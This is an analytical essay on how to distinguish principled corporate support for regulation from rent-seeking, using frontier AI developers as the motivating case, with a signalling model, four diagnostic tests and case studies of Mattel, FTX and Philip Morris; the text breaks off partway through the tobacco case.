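# Telling principled corporate support for regulation from rent-seeking

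## Why a company might ask to be regulated

Companies usually oppose rules that would cost them money. Some ask for such rules anyway, and economists and political scientists have long debated why, mostly in studies of older industries such as trucking, tobacco and energy. The debate became prominent in artificial intelligence in 2023, when frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) began telling governments that their own products needed oversight. A company that asks for regulation may be giving *principled support*, backing a rule for its public benefit even at a net loss to itself. Or it may be *rent-seeking*, trying to gain income through government rules rather than by producing something more valuable.

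Principled support and rent-seeking are hard to tell apart from the outside. Imagine a bill that would make every developer of large AI models publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor. One company's managers think a future model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they would give up profit to reduce that risk. Another company's managers already employ people who can handle an audit, and they believe two smaller rivals could not afford such staff. Both companies endorse the bill in nearly identical press releases about balancing innovation with safety. Better evidence of their motives includes who bears the cost, which companies the size limits cover, whether each company's private lobbying matches its public statement, and what each does if the bill gets stricter.

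### The motives

The most straightforward reason for a company to ask for regulation is that it believes its technology is dangerous. People who build a technology may see its hazards early, but a company that takes precautions alone can lose ground to rivals that skip them. A law that binds every company removes that disadvantage. Even a sincere company therefore has a reason to want its competitors regulated, so wanting this does not prove bad faith.

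A less flattering explanation is that the company wants regulation because it raises competitors' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) described how a firm can push competitors out of a market by making business more expensive for them, whereas earlier concern had been about firms that cut prices. Regulation can do this when the cost of compliance is fixed. Macedoni and Weinberger give the example of a $500,000 compliance bill, which is a quarter of the revenue of a firm that takes in $2 million and about 0.00025% of the revenue of one that takes in $200 billion. If the small firm closes, the large one picks up some of its customers, and it comes out ahead if their business is worth more than its own compliance bill. In their model, firms of every size resist a tax on each unit sold.

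To test the idea, Macedoni and Weinberger labelled a sample of US lobbying reports by hand, then trained an algorithm on it to sort more than 20,000 reports by whether the firm wanted more regulation or less. Among firms with similar amounts of capital, those at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive rules than those at the 25th. The pattern held after they accounted for lobbying budgets, research spending and reputation scores. This is a correlation across firms, so it doesn't show what the managers of any one firm want. They also found that, among firms of similar size, those with heavy physical investments tend to oppose regulation. Frontier developers are large and also depend on enormous computing facilities, so it isn't obvious from these results whether to expect them to support regulation or oppose it.

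A company may also back a mild rule to keep out a harsh one. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it could protect the railroads against "hasty and crude legislation". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, warn that scholars have relied too heavily on this letter, since it shows only what one interested lawyer expected the commission to do. Still, the letter is about as direct as evidence of motive gets. Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, call the tactic hedging. One of their examples is the European PVC industry, which lobbied in the 1990s for a self-regulatory programme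 after European Union institutions called for drastic cuts in the heavy metals it used.

A company that sells across the United States may also want a single national standard to save the expense of complying with a different law in every state. Vormedal and Meckling describe a competitive motive as well. After Germany began to require catalytic converters in the 1980s, German carmakers lobbied for a Europe-wide rule on the same emissions so that foreign rivals would bear the same cost. A company can want a single rule whether that rule is strict or weak, so its support should be judged by how strict a rule it seeks and what would happen to existing state laws.

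Protection from lawsuits is easier to overlook, because the protective clause can sit inside a bill that does impose duties. Such a clause, called a *safe harbour*, shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify AI developers who volunteer for oversight. Certified developers would in return be protected from civil suits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball intends this protection to encourage developers to meet a heightened standard of care. A company could support such a law because it wants the higher standard or because it wants the protection, and it would describe its position in the same words either way.

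Lastly, asking for rules can win public trust or prevent its loss. According to Vormedal and Meckling, European food retailers came to support import restrictions on genetically modified food in the 1990s because they feared for their brands.

These motives mix inside a single firm. A safety researcher may want a bill because of the danger, the general counsel may want it for the safe harbour, and an investor may wish the company had kept quiet, but the chief executive signs one letter for the company. Vormedal and Meckling note that leadership, ownership, culture and investor pressure all affect how a firm reads its own interests. They call support "sincere" when the policy matches the firm's material interest, and "strategic" when the firm would prefer something else but gives in to political pressure. By that definition, the company with the audit staff in the example above is sincere.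 They expect sincere support to last and strategic support to turn back into opposition when the pressure lifts. If they are right, lasting support is not enough to show that a company is acting on principle, because support for a profitable policy also lasts.

### Rent-seeking and capture

Rent-seeking and regulatory capture are different accusations, though people often treat them as the same. The economist Gordon Tullock originated the idea of rent-seeking in 1967 and Anne Krueger named it in 1974, according to Econlib's encyclopedia entry, which lists subsidies, tariffs and rules that hamper competitors among its usual aims. Tullock saw that the effort is itself a waste, because the money a firm spends lobbying for a transfer produces nothing. Rent-seeking is therefore something a company does, and it can fail.

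*Regulatory capture* means that rules or regulators serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges it must give an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that an industry profits from a rule is not enough. They also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence has reduced the regulation's value but not eliminated it.

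The economist George Stigler did the most to make people suspicious of regulation that companies like. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that industries prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies because subsidies would attract new firms that would share the money.

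Readers now take Stigler's article as the founding text on regulatory capture, though it never uses that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket argues that Stigler overclaimed and could not easily explain why the United States repealed so many of its entry and price controls within about a decade. It also criticizes him for writing about "the industry" as if it were united, when firms fight one another over regulation. This last objection matters most for AI, since developers often disagree about the same bill.

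The other standard reference is *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) by Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. Yandle observed that Baptists campaigned for laws closing bars on Sundays, and that bootleggers supported the same laws because they shut down the legal competition. He thought such alliances do best when the "solution" to a real public concern also moves money towards an organised group.

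Yandle's bootlegger and Baptist were separate people, but a frontier developer can be both at once. A rule can also be worth having even when a company seeks rents through it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays the economist Sam Peltzman's examples of US drug-testing requirements and the Dodd-Frank banking rules of 2010, which may do good on balance but burden small firms more than large ones.

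### How AI companies influence policy

Two studies have looked at the AI industry directly. For one, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, research and civil society, most of them in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The experts named agenda-setting (influence over which problems and remedies policymakers consider at all) in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, industry influence over academics in 10, and the withholding or selective release of information in nine.

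Most of the experts feared that capture would bring weak rules or none, whereas in the popular story incumbents demand heavy rules to keep newcomers out. Only three interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of those played it down. One said that developers had not yet commercialised their products and so had no market to protect. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered compared with the expense of billion-dollar training runs. The first reason is much weaker now that the companies have large businesses to defend.

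The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about why a company would advocate regulation. One thought that some companies do put public safety first. Another agreed that some firms mean well but thought that more self-interested ones could co-opt their positions. A third said that companies could gain a political advantage over competitors whose conduct is unpopular. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies want to write their existing practices into law, which spares them new spending and forces rivals to match them. These are informed opinions from a small, non-random sample. Wei and colleagues add, citing press reports, that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. They also caution against concluding that anyone had already captured US AI policy, and most of their interviewees did not believe that anyone had.

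In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to "ethics washing", and searched 100 news articles for them. Of these articles, 25 came from a collection that researchers had assembled on the subject, and 75 were Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits. They counted 249 instances. The most frequent kinds were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion or strained reading of existing laws. The most common justification, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 articles, and about inconsistent rules in seven.

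The totals deserve less weight than the list of mechanisms. Lobbying turned up in 40% of the hand-collected articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, so the totals depend a good deal on which articles were chosen. Two people coded each article. Before discussing their differences, they had chosen identical mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues do not claim that the mechanisms caused any policy outcome, and by the standard of Carpenter and Moss, most of what they counted is attempted influence. Their coding scheme also has little room for a company that sincerely asks for a costly rule.

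Neither study can show how common principled support is, but together they suggest that AI companies have mostly pushed for less regulation. When an AI company endorses a bill, the possibility that it hopes to prevent stricter rules deserves at least as much attention as the possibility that it hopes to keep out start-ups.

### The language of AI bills

Many AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a *compute threshold*. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Ball explains that a threshold set at today's frontier will later cover ordinary models from smaller firms, and that some thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which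 owed much of their ability to a further stage of training. He would rather regulate companies than models. A threshold that exempts a company's rivals now may apply to them in three years.

*Licensing* requires a developer to get government permission before it trains or releases a model, and is the most direct control on market entry that a bill can contain. In a *third-party audit*, an outside organisation checks whether the developer does what the law or its own safety plan requires. How useful the audit is depends heavily on who picks and pays the auditor. *Preemption* occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower one's, as when Congress displaces state law. A *carve-out* exempts particular firms, products or conduct.

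The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter it. Ball notes that users can often remove the safeguards with little computing power, and that the developer frequently cannot monitor what they do. A duty to monitor use would therefore come close to banning the release of open weights, while companies that run their models on their own servers could meet it routinely.

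Bills also change as they move through a legislature. In Congress and nearly every state, a committee holds hearings on a bill, amends it, and either votes it forward or lets it die. The full chamber can amend it again before voting. The second chamber repeats the process, and both must agree on the same text before the president or governor signs or vetoes it. An endorsement therefore applies to one version of a bill, and a company that supported the March draft may oppose the August text, or the reverse.

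Companies and advocacy groups have standard phrases for positions between support and opposition. "Support if amended" means the organisation will back the bill once legislators make the changes it names. "Oppose unless amended" means it will fight the bill until they do. The first sounds friendlier, but either could come with the same list of changes, which might fix a drafting error or remove the only section with penalties.

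## Four tests, and when an endorsement is evidence

An endorsement is evidence of a company's motives only if a company with different motives would probably have kept quiet. Economists have studied this kind of inference since Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which describes employers who can see an applicant's schooling but not their ability. If less able people find schooling harder, a degree can identify the able applicants even when the courses taught them nothing useful, because the others would not have thought it worth the effort. A *costly signal* is an act that reveals something about the actor because an insincere actor would find it too burdensome.

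Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses messages that the sender loses nothing by sending. An audience can still learn from such a message if its interests partly overlap with the sender's, but it learns less as those interests diverge. Economists call these messages *cheap talk*, since sincere and insincere speakers can both send them. A press release in favour of a bill may be a costly signal or cheap talk, depending on what the company would lose if the bill passed and how much the press release helps it pass.

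### A model of an endorsement

Suppose a company can endorse a bill or stay silent, and silence pays it nothing. Endorsing pays

*q(B − C + wS) + R*

Here *q* is how much the endorsement raises the bill's chance of passing, and *C* is what the company would spend to comply. *B* is the company's gain from the rule, either because its rivals' costs go up or because the bill heads off a stricter one. *S* is the benefit to the public, and *w* is the weight the company puts on that benefit. *R* is the goodwill that the company earns by endorsing, which it keeps even if the bill dies. A rent-seeker has a *w* of zero, and a sincere firm has a *w* above zero. (This is not Vormedal and Meckling's sense of "sincere".)

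An endorsement separates the two types only if endorsing has a negative payoff for the rent-seeker and a positive one for the sincere firm. Suppose a bill would cost either firm $50 million and bring it $10 million, and endorsing the bill would earn either firm goodwill worth $2 million. The sincere firm also values the public benefit at $60 million. If an endorsement raises the chance of passage by 10 percentage points, the rent-seeker's payoff in millions of dollars is 0.1 × (10 − 50) + 2 = −2, so it stays silent. The sincere firm's payoff is 0.1 × (10 − 50 + 60) + 2 = 4, so it endorses, although the bill would leave it $40 million poorer.

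Small changes to these numbers remove the separation. The payoffs below are in millions of dollars, with C = 50, wS = 60 and R = 2 throughout.

| Case | Rent-seeker | Sincere firm | Who endorses |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1, B = 10 | −2 | 4 | Only the sincere firm |
| q = 0.01, B = 10 | 1.6 | 2.2 | Both |
| q = 0.1, B = 60 | 3 | 9 | Both |

When the endorsement hardly affects the outcome, the rent-seeker gains $2 million of goodwill at an expected cost of $0.4 million. When the rule would bring in $60 million, the rent-seeker wants it to pass. The rent-seeker would endorse the rule in either case, so an observer learns nothing from the endorsement.

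Starting from the first row, the rent-seeker switches to endorsing if *q* falls below 5 percentage points, if *B* rises above $30 million, or if *R* rises above $4 million. The limit on goodwill is a problem because endorsing earns more goodwill if the public begins to treat endorsements as proof of good character, and rent-seekers then start to endorse too. Silence can also mislead, because even the sincere firm keeps quiet once compliance would cost it more than $90 million.

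In practice *q* is often small. Many endorsements are written comments to government agencies, which can cite a comment without acting on it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. A company that files a supportive comment can therefore expect some goodwill at little risk.

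### How far an endorsement should move an estimate

Outsiders rarely know any of these quantities exactly, and real companies do not fall into types as neatly as the two in the model. But Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, requires only an estimate of how often each type would endorse.

Suppose 30 of every 100 companies are sincere and the other 70 are rent-seekers. If a bill would cost its supporters little, perhaps 80% of the sincere companies and 60% of the rent-seekers endorse it. That makes 24 sincere endorsers and 42 rent-seeking ones, so an endorser has about a 36% chance of being sincere, only six points higher than before the endorsement. Now suppose the bill is costly, and 70% of the sincere companies endorse it but only 10% of the rent-seekers do. That makes 21 sincere endorsers and 7 rent-seeking ones, so the chance rises to 75%. Fewer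 sincere companies endorse the costly bill, but each endorsement is much better evidence of sincerity. Silence on the costly bill is also informative, since only one in eight of the silent companies is sincere.

The percentages are invented, and for a real bill they would be guesses. Four tests can improve those guesses, and each examines a different part of the model. The burden test compares *C* with *B*. The threshold test looks for *B* in the bill's definitions and exemptions. The consistency test checks whether the company is really trying to raise the chance of passage. The tightening test tracks the company's behaviour as *C* and *q* increase. The same fact can affect more than one result, so passing two tests does not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

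### The burden test

The burden test is whether a rule costs its advocate more than the advocate gains from it, including any gain from harm to rivals. If the cost is clearly greater, a rent-seeker has no reason to want the rule, though it may still want to appear supportive.

Some of the information is easy to get. Legislatures and agencies publish cost estimates for many proposals, and a company's existing practices show how much of the rule it already follows. A company that has published safety plans for two years will spend little to comply with a law that requires them. Estimating *B* takes more work because it requires knowing which rivals would have to change their practices and whether a stricter bill was under consideration when the company made its endorsement.

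Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, models two firms that sell the same product under a climate rule that raises their costs by different amounts. A firm's profits rise with stricter regulation only if the rule adds less than half as much to its unit cost as to its rival's. If a rule adds $2 to one firm's unit cost and $6 to the other's, the first firm gains enough business to increase its profits. If it adds $2 and $3, both firms' profits fall.

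Kennard tested this on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2009. The bill would have capped carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. She started with 8,216 publicly traded US firms in 276 industries and counted a firm as a supporter if it both reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill. She estimated rivals' costs from the share of a firm's competitors in postal areas that relied heavily on coal for electricity or, as an alternative measure, in areas with coal reserves. Because of missing data, the two regressions covered only 531 and 2,722 firms.

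Firms whose rivals' estimated costs were one standard deviation above the average were about 70% more likely to support the bill, a rise from the base rate of 0.8% to roughly 1.4%. The firm's own exposure to coal made no statistically significant difference. Kennard cautions that these are correlations, and a firm may produce somewhere other than its recorded location. Nearly all the firms with high-cost rivals did nothing to support the bill. Even if the relationship is causal, a cost advantage only makes support more likely and doesn't show that any particular supporter was rent-seeking.

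Macedoni and Weinberger linked support to higher sales, but Kennard found no clear link between support and market share. It is therefore better to find out each firm's compliance cost directly than to assume that the largest firm will gain. For example, the aluminium producer Alcoa, which supported the bill, had long-term contracts that supplied nearly 70% of its smelting with hydroelectric power. Its competitor Noranda ran its only smelter on power from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal, and it threatened to move to Mexico if the bill became law.

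Share prices give another estimate of who gains. Kennard compared manufacturers' returns after the House vote with the returns expected from the overall market's movement. Manufacturers did worse than expected on average, but in many industries a minority did better, presumably because investors thought the bill would help them. Analysts can do the same calculation for any listed company that endorses a bill, although one company's share price moves for many reasons in a given week.

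The sum also depends on competitors the rule doesn't cover. Genovese (2019) argues that heavily polluting firms in sectors exposed to trade are less able to absorb climate regulation. Kennard found that rivals' costs predicted support less well among firms facing the most import competition, which is consistent with Genovese's argument, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Firms may also gain by avoiding a stricter rule. In *Market responses to global governance*, Genovese argues that firms can profit from international climate agreements that keep lenient domestic rules in place. Her main example is the European Union's carbon market, which gave major firms free permits between 2005 and 2008. An analyst who looked only at the agreement's costs to those firms would have missed this gain.

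For frontier AI, the size of *B* is disputable. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that training costs and scarce talent, data and computing power already pushed the market for the most capable models towards monopoly. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees similarly thought that regulation adds little to existing barriers to entry. But a leading developer could still gain a great deal from a rule that hampered one of its few serious rivals.

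The burden test wrongly flags a company that prepared early because it took the danger seriously. Complying now costs it little, so it looks like a firm that wants to punish slower rivals. A profitable rule can also be a good one, as DuPont's support for the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals suggests. A company can cheat the test by exaggerating its own costs, most simply by describing work it already does as a new sacrifice.

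### The threshold test

The threshold test is to check which companies a law's size limits and exemptions cover, and where the advocate falls relative to them. Suppose an audit costs every covered company $5 million a year, and the law exempts companies with revenue below $20 million. A company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.025% of it, and a company with $50 million pays 10%. A company with $15 million pays nothing and may pick up customers from the $50 million company. The burden relative to revenue is heaviest just above the limit. Support from the $50 million company would be surprising, and therefore better evidence of principle than support from the exempt company, which gives up almost nothing by endorsing the law.

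An analyst can apply the test by reading the bill's definitions, listing the companies on each side of the line, and working out which others will cross it in the next few years. Earlier drafts may show who asked for the line to move. The advocate's response to proposals that would make compliance cheaper for its rivals is also informative. In Kennard's model, lowering the weaker firm's compliance cost can reduce the stronger firm's lobbying so much that the final rule is less strict. A company that wants a rule for its public benefit should welcome, or at least not oppose, public money for small firms' audits.

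A threshold that favours its advocate may still be in the right place. If only the largest AI models can cause a certain kind of harm, a law that spares small developers is sensible, and small developers who support it need not be cynical. Conversely, a law without a size limit may still favour large companies, because only they may be able to meet its conditions. The US toy-safety law of 2008 is a useful case.

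In 2007 Mattel, the largest toymaker in the United States, and its subsidiary Fisher-Price recalled more than 2 million toys in six recalls over lead contamination. Several dozen other companies also recalled products. Congress responded with a law that set strict limits on lead and required companies of every size to have third parties test their children's products. The law also let the Consumer Product Safety Commission approve a manufacturer's own laboratory as a "firewalled" third party if the laboratory had safeguards against corporate pressure. *Third-Party Safety Tests Not Required by Mattel* (Kerr, 2009) reports that Mattel pushed hard for this provision and spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2008.

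In 2009 the commission approved seven Mattel laboratories, the first to receive the status, by a vote of 3–0 and without a press release. Kerr (2010), in *Mattel can use own labs for safety tests*, reports that the commission approved two more the following April. According to ToyMania, smaller companies had to pay outside laboratories between several hundred and several thousand dollars per item. ToyMania also carried a complaint from an association of handmade-toy makers that only very large manufacturers could meet the conditions for a firewalled laboratory. A consumer advocate quoted in the San Mateo Daily Journal compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse.

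Mattel had a reasonable defence. It owned its factories, which let it test products a few feet from the production line. It said that it tested more than any other toy company and also sent some products to outside laboratories. By August 2009 it had had no further lead recalls. The Consumer Product Safety Commission required firewalled laboratories to satisfy a review committee, and other companies had applied for the same status. The provision may have saved Mattel money without making its toys less safe. But Mattel, whose recalls had helped prompt the law, still had a cheaper way to comply than most of its competitors. An analyst who looked only for a size limit in 2008 would have found none and missed this advantage.

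### The consistency test

The consistency test is whether a company's private lobbying, trade associations and political spending match its public statement. A company that praises a bill in public and works against it in private can earn goodwill without helping the bill pass.

The records are patchy. In US federal lobbying reports, companies list the bills they lobbied on but need not disclose which side they took. Letters to legislators and emails released through lawsuits or records requests are more useful. Written comments to agencies are mostly public. Tran and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and needed freedom-of-information requests for only 146. In the 2,664 comments they analysed, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups did in comments of the same length. The filings are probably a better guide to what companies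 want than to whether their reasons are sound.

A mismatch may be innocent. A company can support a bill and privately ask for a correction to a badly drafted clause. Its trade association may oppose the bill because other members outvoted it. In such cases, it helps to look at what the company asked for and whether it publicly disagreed with its association. A company can most easily game the test by letting its association oppose the bill, or by making its important requests by telephone.

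Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, is a well-known example of someone who supported regulation in public and whose private words came out. In *Testimony of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022), he urged the US Senate's agriculture committee to consider a larger role for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which had already licensed FTX's US derivatives business. Schwartz (2022), in *SBF is about to be grilled by Congress*, reports that Bankman-Fried gave tens of millions of dollars to political campaigns and helped shape a Senate bill that would have expanded the CFTC's oversight and funding. The head of a crypto trade association called him and FTX the driving force behind the bill. Bankman-Fried also met the CFTC's chair ten times about an application from his company. In October 2022 he told a Washington audience that FTX was "totally on board with regulation",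 according to The Block's *Bankman-Fried ‘totally on board’ with crypto regulation* (2022).

FTX filed for bankruptcy the next month, after Bankman-Fried had directed customers' money to his own trading firm and lost billions of dollars. Days later, the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper asked him in private messages whether his talk of wanting good regulations had been mostly public relations. He replied "yeah just PR", according to White's *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried*. He added an obscenity about regulators and wrote that they "make everything worse". The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried says 'f\*ck regulators' in wide-ranging interview with Vox* (2022) reports that, hours after Vox published the exchange, he said he had been venting and had not meant the messages to be public. At his sentencing for fraud in 2024, the judge said he regarded the lobbying for regulation as "an act". Bankman-Fried lost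 his appeal in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

The messages are good evidence that he did not believe what he had said about regulation, but weaker evidence of why FTX lobbied. Ten meetings and a Senate bill are a lot of work for good publicity alone, and FTX had something to gain from the bill itself, which would have given more power to an agency that already licensed the company. The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which might otherwise have regulated much of the industry, called the bill "too light-touch". Supporters of decentralised finance, in which software takes the place of an exchange like FTX, also objected, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried elaborates on DCCPA, but not everyone is buying it* (2022).

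Private messages can be dishonest too. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*, observed that much of what Bankman-Fried told Piper also looked like public relations. He was writing to a journalist after his reputation had collapsed, and he may have preferred being seen as cynical to being seen as a thief.

Bankman-Fried would probably have passed a consistency test in October 2022. His speeches, meetings and donations all supported regulation, and he had not yet written the messages that contradicted them. The burden and threshold tests would have raised more doubts at the time, because anyone could look up which agency had licensed FTX and which competitors disliked the bill.

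### The tightening test

The tightening test checks what the advocate does when a proposal becomes stricter or comes close to passing. An early endorsement may cost almost nothing because most bills die. In the example with *C* at $50 million and *B* at $10 million, both firms endorse when their support adds one percentage point to the bill's chances. If a close final vote raises that to 20 points, the sincere firm's payoff rises from $2.2 million to $6 million, while the rent-seeker's falls from $1.6 million to −$6 million and it needs an excuse to withdraw its support.

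A stricter draft has a similar effect. If *C* rises from $50 million to $80 million with *q* at 0.1, the rent-seeker's payoff is −$5 million, while the sincere firm still gets $1 million even if the change adds nothing to the public benefit. An endorsement is also weak evidence once a bill is certain to pass, because it can't affect the result and so again costs the company little.

The evidence comes from comparing each dated version of the bill with the company's dated letters about it, up to the last letter before the final vote or the governor's signature. If the company withdrew its support, what matters is which change it objected to. A sincere company may object to an amendment that adds expense without making anyone safer, so a withdrawal doesn't suggest insincerity if the company can point to such an amendment and still supports the rest of the bill. Objecting to the penalties, or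 raising new objections each time the legislature resolves the old ones, is stronger evidence of insincerity.

A rent-seeker can pass this test by sincerely supporting a stricter rule that hurts its rivals more. Kennard describes how Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest utility, opposed a renewable-energy requirement that the state's voters approved in 2004. Xcel then found that it could comply easily, while competitors with older gas plants faced a much heavier burden. It gained market share, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter requirement. Support for a stricter rule is therefore good evidence of principle only if the burden test has already shown that the company would lose from it.

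Companies can also game the test by asking for something stricter elsewhere. A company that opposes a state bill may call for a stronger national law, knowing that Congress is unlikely to pass one. This commits it to little unless it also puts money and lobbyists behind the national law. A company can also endorse a bill early, collect the praise, and attach amendments that would remove the expensive parts.

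### Whether the charge can be refuted

Defenders of companies that support regulation fairly complain that critics accuse a company of wanting to shut out smaller rivals if it backs a strict bill, and of writing its own rules if it backs a weak one. If every position counts as evidence of rent-seeking, the accusation is unfalsifiable and critics learn nothing from the company's behaviour.

Under Bayes' rule, if a company's support for a bill should raise suspicion about its motives, its refusal to support the same bill must lower that suspicion. Critics who find both suspicious are making a mistake. The company's admirers make the same mistake if they treat its endorsements as proof of principle and its opposition as proof that the bills were badly written.

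The complaint does not show that the accusation is meaningless, because "rent-seeking" covers different strategies that would lead a company to behave differently. A company that wants to exclude smaller rivals should favour high fixed costs, resist exemptions and subsidies for small firms, and keep supporting the bill as it gets stricter. One that wants to prevent a harsher rule should favour mild duties, push for them to override stricter laws, and lose interest if the harsher rule is defeated. A company is unlikely to do all of this on a single bill. The critic has to choose one of these accusations and should say beforehand what would count against it.

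Suppose a bill requires audits, and a critic thinks its largest corporate supporter wants to bankrupt smaller competitors. Before the committee meets, the critic writes down that the accusation will be weaker if the company accepts an amendment paying for small firms' audits. The critic expects 70% of sincere firms and 20% of rent-seekers to accept it. Starting again from a 30% chance that the company is sincere, acceptance raises the estimate to 60% and refusal lowers it to about 14%. If the critic would have explained away either response, the estimate should stay at 30%.

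Carpenter and Moss set a similar standard for allegations of regulatory capture. Tran and colleagues, citing Carpenter, note that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. The group may have been right, or regulators may have reached the same view on their own.

Nobody can make a strict prediction about a bill that has already passed or failed, but an analyst can still read the text, work out who would gain and lose, and decide what each motive would lead a company to do before looking up what it did. The analyst must then apply the same criteria to the company's rivals, including any whose position the analyst shares.

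## Philip Morris and the US tobacco law of 2009

The tobacco company Philip Morris spent much of the 1990s fighting federal regulation and most of the next decade asking for it. Lawsuits made many of its internal files public, so the case can be used to check the four tests. An analyst can apply them to what outsiders knew before Congress acted in 2009, then compare the results with what executives were writing to one another.

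In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes on the grounds that they deliver a drug, nicotine. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency this power. A few weeks before the ruling, Philip Morris had announced that it was open to some regulation. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker 2009) describes the company's troubles over the previous decade. Tobacco executives had sworn to Congress that cigarettes were not addictive, the industry had agreed to a $206 billion settlement with 46 states, and Philip Morris's shares had lost $83 billion in value in 1998 and 1999.

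Philip Morris denied that it had reversed itself. In a 2001 white paper, which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) summarises, the company said that the FDA's 1996 approach would have forced the agency to ban cigarettes, since nobody could show that they were safe. It wanted Congress to write new rules specifically for cigarettes. Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Touts FDA Regulation of Cigarettes* describes a company lobbyist arriving at a Kentucky warehouse in 2002 to win over tobacco farmers, who were old allies. Several of them wore "Keep FDA off the Farm!" caps that Philip Morris had given them.

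Philip Morris first favoured two narrow bills, which public health groups opposed and which failed. It then negotiated in secret with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a leading anti-smoking group. According to Roll Call's *How Philip Morris, Tobacco Foes Tied the Knot* (2004), the two people most closely involved passed each other without a word after the press conference on the deal. The resulting bill passed the Senate in 2004 but not the House. Congress passed a later version, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, in June 2009. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, the next two largest cigarette makers, opposed it. They accepted FDA regulation in principle but feared that this bill would entrench Philip Morris, which had about half the market.

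### The provisions that affect competition

The law lets the FDA set standards for tobacco products and reduce their nicotine, but the agency may not cut nicotine to zero or ban cigarettes. The law also requires large graphic warnings on packs, restricts words such as "light", and charges manufacturers fees to pay for the regulation. Four other provisions more directly affect who sells cigarettes.

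The law required the FDA to reissue its 1996 advertising limits, which banned brand sponsorship of sporting events and restricted advertisements in publications with many young readers to black text on white. Most smokers already know Marlboro, so a lesser-known brand loses more when it cannot advertise. But the 1998 settlement had already ended many forms of cigarette advertising, and the constitutional protection of speech limited what more the FDA could do. Barker adds that less advertising would probably shrink the whole market. If total sales fell by 4%, a company with half the market would have to raise its share to about 52% to sell as many cigarettes as before.

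The second provision sets a cut-off date. Products on sale on 15 February 2007, the day the sponsors introduced that year's version of the bill, need no FDA approval to stay on the market. This protected Marlboro, but also the established brands of Reynolds and Lorillard. It disadvantaged the companies that had yet to launch a product.

Newer products generally need the FDA's permission, unless the agency finds them substantially equivalent to something already on sale or only a minor modification of it. Philip Morris's new products face the same review, but a market leader can rely on its existing brands, while a challenger may need a new product to attract customers. Landman (2009) reports that Joel Nitzkin of the American Association of Public Health Physicians called the bill "a big gift to Philip Morris" because it protected existing products and obstructed newer ones that might do less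 harm.

Finally, the law banned flavours such as strawberry and chocolate in cigarettes but exempted menthol, leaving the FDA to decide later whether to ban it. Philip Morris sold menthol cigarettes and gained from the exemption, but Lorillard probably gained more, since its main brand, Newport, was a menthol. The exemption therefore fits poorly with the theory that Philip Morris shaped every clause to hurt its rivals. It looks more like a concession to the whole industry.

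### The health groups and their critics

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and the main cancer, heart and lung charities backed the bill because tobacco was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year and was exempt from even basic rules on ingredient disclosure and testing. They thought only the FDA had the expertise to regulate it. They had said that a weak bill would be worse than none, and the 2009 text was much stronger than the bills they had rejected in 2001. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, had concluded in 2007 that large and lasting reductions in smoking would require stronger federal regulation.

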